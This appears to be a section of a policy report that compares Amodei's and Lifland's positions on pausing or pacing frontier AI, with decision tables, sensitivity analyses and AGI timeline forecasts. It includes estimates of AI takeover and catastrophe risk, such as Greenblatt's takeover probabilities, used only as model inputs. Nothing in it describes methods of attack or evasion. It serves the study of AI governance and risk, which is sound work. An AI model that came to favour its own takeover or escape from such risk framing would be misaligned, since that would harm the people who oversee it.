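In November, Amodei called a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. He cited his fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He proposed a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI.

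His judgement that a pause is infeasible fits Anthropic's description of what a pause would require. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that several leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. Trump opposes even a slowdown, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

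Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States and its allies. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures to stop rivals from training their AI on the outputs of American models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures like these give the leader more time. Halving how fast the follower learns from the leader extends the longest pause the leader can take alone from 12 months to 15.2 and cuts the risk after that pause from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the pause to 13.5 months and cuts the risk to 24%.

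Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks small. ChinaTalk's forecast, described earlier, also supports part of Amodei's position, because it concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. But that conclusion is about keeping the lead, and a country can keep its lead and still not have enough time to solve alignment.

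### Lifland's case for a long slowdown

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping on safety research (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary.

He would begin with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate one of two deals. The first, Plan S, is the 2025 draft treaty. The second, Plan A, is the AI Futures Project's own proposal, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If China is determined to race regardless, the United States would switch to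 Plan B and develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for evaluators and testing, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He also likes the proposed speed limit, a waiting period before a company can use a much stronger model to develop its successors. But his group's forecasts suggest the speed limit would gain little time. The forecasts assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

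| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by six weeks. The group estimates that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued.

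Five months is less than half the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, five months of research would lower it to 19% at Binder's rate of progress and to 13% at Gan's. Amodei's outline would let a government agency make the waiting period much longer, which Lifland recommends.

A longer waiting period could also raise the risk of catastrophe if only one country adopts it. Gan tests a rule that makes a country's researchers use models from some months earlier. Like the monthly risk ceiling described earlier, this rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, from 75% to 68%, but raises the overall chance from 80% to 87% when the follower races. If the leader instead limits capability research to 5% of compute throughout and gives 25% to safety, the overall chance falls to 41%. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference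 for caps on research compute, although several of the model's main assumptions come from that group.

Growing compute is a problem for Lifland's preferred deals. Plan A includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. To last that long, the pause would need cheaper monitoring, larger gains from cooperation or slower growth in compute.

### The two positions as inputs

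Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down, and neither wants China to reach superintelligence first. Their disagreement is mostly about three inputs.

| Input | Amodei | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without a slowdown | 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, as quoted in the draft treaty | The AI Futures Project's worked example uses 75% |
| Time needed to make the risk very small | Perhaps a year or two | Many years |
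| What to do about China | Stay ahead through export controls and security, and coordinate where possible | Pause first, seek a deal, and race slowly only if that fails |

In this report's own calculation, "very small" means 2%. Research must remove 68% of the remaining risk each year to reduce it from 20% to 2% in two years, which is close to the rate in Gan's scenario. It must remove 30% a year to reduce the risk from 75% to 2% in ten years.

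The table compares a one-year national slowdown with a ten-year treaty. It shows how much the treaty can raise the chance of lasting tyranny or a permanent ban before the slowdown becomes the better choice. Both outcomes are given a value of 0, and the yearly risk of other disasters is set at 0.1%.

| Starting risk | Research removes 68% a year | Research removes 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | **5.5%** (Amodei's inputs) | 12.7% |
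| 75% | 23.0% | **50.8%** (Lifland's inputs) |

With inputs like Amodei's, even a small chance that the treaty ends in tyranny or a permanent ban makes it the worse choice. If pacing gained two years instead of one, the limit, meaning the highest such chance at which the treaty is still better, would fall to 1.2%. With inputs like Lifland's, the treaty is better even if that chance is almost 50%. This difference comes more from the starting risk than from the speed of research. Greenblatt estimates a 7% chance of AI takeover with a strong treaty and 13% with a national effort. These estimates favour a treaty on safety, but they imply a limit of about 6.5%, close to the one from Amodei's inputs.

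The same numbers imply a minimum chance of success for a treaty to be worth attempting. If a failed attempt lets a rival win, and that is as bad as extinction, the minimum is 94% with Amodei's inputs but only 49% with Lifland's. If failure just returns the country to a national slowdown, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Lifland's fallback is meant to limit the harm from failure in this way. But a pause during negotiations uses up the lead that the United States would need for a slow race afterwards. With a 12-month lead, the plan works only if China makes its intentions clear well within the year.

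## How timelines and other assumptions change the answer

Amodei's and Lifland's inputs lead to different conclusions about a treaty, and neither can prove that his are correct. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes a model's inputs to see when its answer changes. The analyst can vary one input at a time, vary two together, or draw all of them at random from distributions that reflect the uncertainty in each. The analyst can also work out which input would most improve the decision if its true value were known.

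### One input at a time

In the original worked example, regulation cut *m* from 30% to 22.5% and raised *a* from 10% to 15%, with *v* at 0. Expected value rose by a net 2.9 percentage points. The table changes one of these inputs at a time, over illustrative ranges.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Net gain from regulation | Regulation is harmful if the input is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
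| *m* without regulation | 30% | 5% to 80% | −3.7 to +16.0 points | Below 19% |
| Share of *m* that regulation removes | 25% | 5% to 40% | −2.2 to +6.7 points | Below 14% |
| *a* with regulation | 15% | 8% to 25% | +8.3 to −4.9 points | Above 18.7% |
| *v* | 0 | −0.5 to 0.9 | +0.6 to +7.0 points | Below −0.62 |

The initial misalignment risk changes the result most, partly because it has the widest range. Changing the value of tyranny within the range used here never reverses the answer, but it would if the range went down to −1. Tables like this one therefore depend heavily on who chooses the ranges.

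People disagree widely about the initial risk, so the next table shows how much authoritarian risk each of them should tolerate. It again assumes that regulation removes a quarter of *m*, that *a* is 10% without regulation and that *v* is 0.

| *m* without regulation | Highest *a* at which regulation breaks even | Net gain if regulation raises *a* to 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 11.2% | −3.7 points |
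| 10% | 12.4% | −2.4 points |
| 30% | 18.7% | +2.9 points |
| 50% | 28% | +8.1 points |
| 80% | 55% | +16.0 points |

The last column shows how people who agree about a law's effects can disagree about whether it helps. If *m* is 5%, removing a quarter of it raises the chance of a good future by only 1.1 points. The extra authoritarian risk lowers that chance by 4.8 points, because it applies to every future that avoids catastrophe, and nearly all of them do. If *m* is 80%, the same law adds 18 points by preventing catastrophes, and the extra authoritarian risk subtracts only 2, since only 40% of futures avoid catastrophe.

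An estimate of AI risk within a factor of ten isn't good enough for judging a law that delays AI. Initial risks of 5% and 50% give opposite answers about a law that raises *a* to 15%. McAleese argued that such an estimate is good enough, which may be true when comparing AI with asteroids.

### A law that arrives too late

The examples so far assume that the law takes effect before AGI arrives. If there is a 50% chance that AGI comes first, and the law then does nothing to reduce *m*, an initial *m* of 30% falls to an average of 26.25% under the law instead of 22.5%. The highest tolerable *a* drops from 18.7% to 14.6%, so a law that brings 15% authoritarian risk changes from worthwhile to slightly harmful. That law becomes harmful once the chance that AGI comes first passes 45%.

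The next table varies both the initial risk and the chance of being late. Each entry is the highest *a* at which the law breaks even.

| *m* without regulation | Law certainly in time | 25% chance it is late | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 28% | 24.2% | 20% | 15.3% |
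| 80% | 55% | 48.6% | 40% | 28% |

These limits assume that a late law still gives the government its new powers, and that those powers carry the same authoritarian risk as if the law had come in time. If a late law brought no extra authoritarian risk, its lateness would reduce the benefit but leave the limit at 18.7%. A law that comes too late for the first AGI might still restrain the more powerful systems that follow.

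### How soon AGI might arrive

The chance of being late depends on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes some of the most widely used evidence. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

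If that trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. If the time horizon instead doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, they would take 43 months, until mid-2030 (neither date is METR's). But a long time horizon may not be enough for AGI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction.

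Measuring long tasks is also difficult. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling rate, that interval spans 13 months of progress. Some modelling choices matter much less. When METR (2026) tested its own assumptions, capping tasks at eight hours lowered the 50% time horizon by 10% to 15%, or less than a month of progress.

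The AI Futures Project has drawn the strongest conclusions from recent evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman researcher:

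| Method | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up software research as its capabilities rise | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI speeds up staff by their own account | Mid-2028 |

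The forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest influence on the group. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Before the report, even the most aggressive forecast in the group was a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

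Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents finish an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a time horizon of under four hours on OpenAI's real work. At METR's doubling rate, this is at least ten months behind the 27-hour figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that the gap is widening, because the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time have grown longer much more slowly than forecasters expected.

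The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that he had cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead warned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite one would be enough.

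In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The blogger Scott Alexander had longer timelines before the November reports. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

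These forecasts can stand in for the chance that a law is late, although none of the forecasters uses them this way. Suppose a law would take effect at the start of 2028 and *m* is 30%. Alexander's 25% gives a limit of 16.7%, so a law that raised *a* to 15% would be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project's range gives limits from 15.9% down to 13.3%, so whether the same law is worthwhile depends on which of the project's forecasters is right. But a group that expects AGI this soon may also expect it to be very dangerous. With the project's illustrative 75% risk, the limit is 28.7% even with a 65% chance that the law is late.

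### Why short timelines have opposite effects

If AGI is coming soon, researchers have had less time to make it safe, so more risk remains that a delay could reduce. They would also spend the extra time studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. But a legislature may take years to pass a law and set up a regulator, and a delay that starts after AGI arrives is of little use.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Suppose that AGI launched today would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A law would take effect in two years and delay AGI by three years.

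| AGI arrives without the law in | *m* without the law | *m* with the law | Highest *a* at which the law breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10% |
| 3 years | 36.5% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| 10 years | 17.4% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| 20 years | 6.1% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

The law is most valuable if AGI would arrive soon after the law takes effect. If the law would raise *a* to 15%, it is clearly worthwhile when AGI is three years away, not quite worthwhile at ten years, and not worthwhile at one year or twenty. So someone whose timelines gradually shorten might first come to support the law and then turn against it.

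A government could respond to very short timelines by acting faster, for example by asking companies to pause while it drafts the law. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Racing ahead would then give the United States less of an advantage than it does in the race models.

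Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than there would be if the crucial events come in 2027, or if it has no fallback if they come later. A law that takes three years to set up would fail the first test, and an emergency pause without a law could fail the second.

### Varying everything at once

Changing one or two inputs at a time can miss combinations that matter. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the answer, and repeats the process many times. Jones used 10 million repetitions to estimate how much to spend on AI safety.

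The one-step formula is simple enough for a small version by hand. Suppose each input has three equally likely values, again invented:

- *m* without regulation is 10%, 30% or 50%.
- Regulation removes 10%, 25% or 40% of that risk.
- *a* with regulation is 10%, 15% or 25%, compared with 10% without it.

Regulation is the better choice in 16 of the 27 combinations and does harm in the other 11. Its average effect is a gain of 1.6 points, but the results range from a loss of 12.8 points to a gain of 18.

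### Inputs that move together

This calculation treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. In the late-law example, the average initial risk was 30% and the chance of being late was 50%. The limit on *a* depends on which worlds have the late law:

| How risk and timing are related | Highest *a* at which the law breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| The law is late when *m* is 50% and in time when *m* is 10% | 11.6% |
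| Risk and timing are unrelated | 14.6% |
| The law is in time when *m* is 50% and late when *m* is 10% | 17.4% |

The first case is plausible because if AGI arrived suddenly, there would be little time for safety research or legislation. The last case could happen if alarming accidents made governments act quickly when the danger was greatest. The averages are the same in every row, so an analyst who knows only the averages can't tell whether a law that brings 15% authoritarian risk is worthwhile.

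Alexander put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed all the risk, and was equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, his estimate would fall to 12%. He leaves it at about 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already fairly safe. Longer timelines and more warnings make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. He also thinks much of a pause's effect would be to postpone the danger.

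### When a few extreme cases decide the result

An average can also depend almost entirely on one unlikely possibility. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that *m* is 5% but gives a 10% chance that it is 80%. A proposed law would cut *m* by a quarter and raise *a* from 10% to 12%. If *m* is 5%, the law lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 percentage points. If *m* is 80%, the law raises it by 17.2 points. The average is a gain of 1 point, so the legislator should vote for the law despite being 90% sure that it does slight harm.

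That vote depends on a guess about the probability that the risk is 80%. If the legislator put that probability at only 4%, the law would no longer be worthwhile, and nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance here.

Extreme values can count against regulation too. In the original example, suppose there is a 99% chance that *v* is 0 and a 1% chance that the regime would cause enormous suffering, making *v* −100. The average *v* is then −1, and regulation changes from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 1.8.

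It is better to calculate the answer with and without extreme values than to discard them, since catastrophe and lasting tyranny are themselves extreme outcomes. If one extreme value determines the result, the debate should be about how likely that value is.

Risks that a very long pause would add also shorten the best wait. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause there would be a 5% chance each of destruction by biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. These risks total about 0.5% a year, five times the hazard in Binder's example. At that rate, the best wait for a 20% AI risk falls from 29 years to 14. Alexander still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be good on balance, and considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

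### Which uncertainty is most worth resolving

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. It is zero if no possible answer would change the decision. In the first table above, moving *v* from −0.5 to 0.9 changed the gain from regulation by more than six points, but regulation was the better choice throughout. Learning where *v* lay within that range would have had no value to a government that knew the other inputs.

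In the 27-case example, a government with no further information would regulate, because the average gain is positive. Suppose it could first learn how much authoritarian risk the law would bring. If the risk was 25%, the law would lose 4.9 points on average, so the government would drop it. The risk is 25% in a third of the cases, so the information is worth 1.6 points on average.

| What the government learns before it decides | Value of the information |
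| --- | --- |
| *a* with regulation | 1.6 points |
| *m* without regulation | 1.3 points |
| Share of *m* that regulation removes | 0.7 points |
| All three | 2.3 points |

Learning the authoritarian risk would double the expected gain from the decision, from 1.6 points to 3.2. With these numbers, research on how governments abuse enforcement powers would be worth slightly more than research on how dangerous AI is, but other distributions could reverse that order. The values of the individual answers don't add up to the total, because learning one answer can make another less useful.

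Information about timing is also valuable. A law that raises *a* to 15% isn't worth passing if it has a 50% chance of being late. If the government could find out in advance whether the law would be in time, it would pass the law only if it would be, and the information would be worth 1.4 points. Real evidence about timelines is much less certain, so it is worth less.

Waiting for information risks passing a law too late, because AGI may arrive in the meantime. In the 27-case example, suppose a law passed today would certainly be in time, and that waiting would reveal the authoritarian risk. Waiting is then the better choice only if it adds less than 37 percentage points to the chance of being late. On Alexander's older timelines, the chance that AGI has arrived rises from 25% in 2027 to 50% in 2034, or about 3.6 percentage points a year, so a year's wait would be well within that limit.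 The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, and on most of that range a year's wait would exceed the limit.

Some of this evidence could be available much sooner. Mother Jones reports that Cotra thinks the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence, and OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. A government could require this reporting now, without first deciding whether to delay AGI. The rules would add little authoritarian risk and could show within months whether the speedup at Anthropic is also happening elsewhere.
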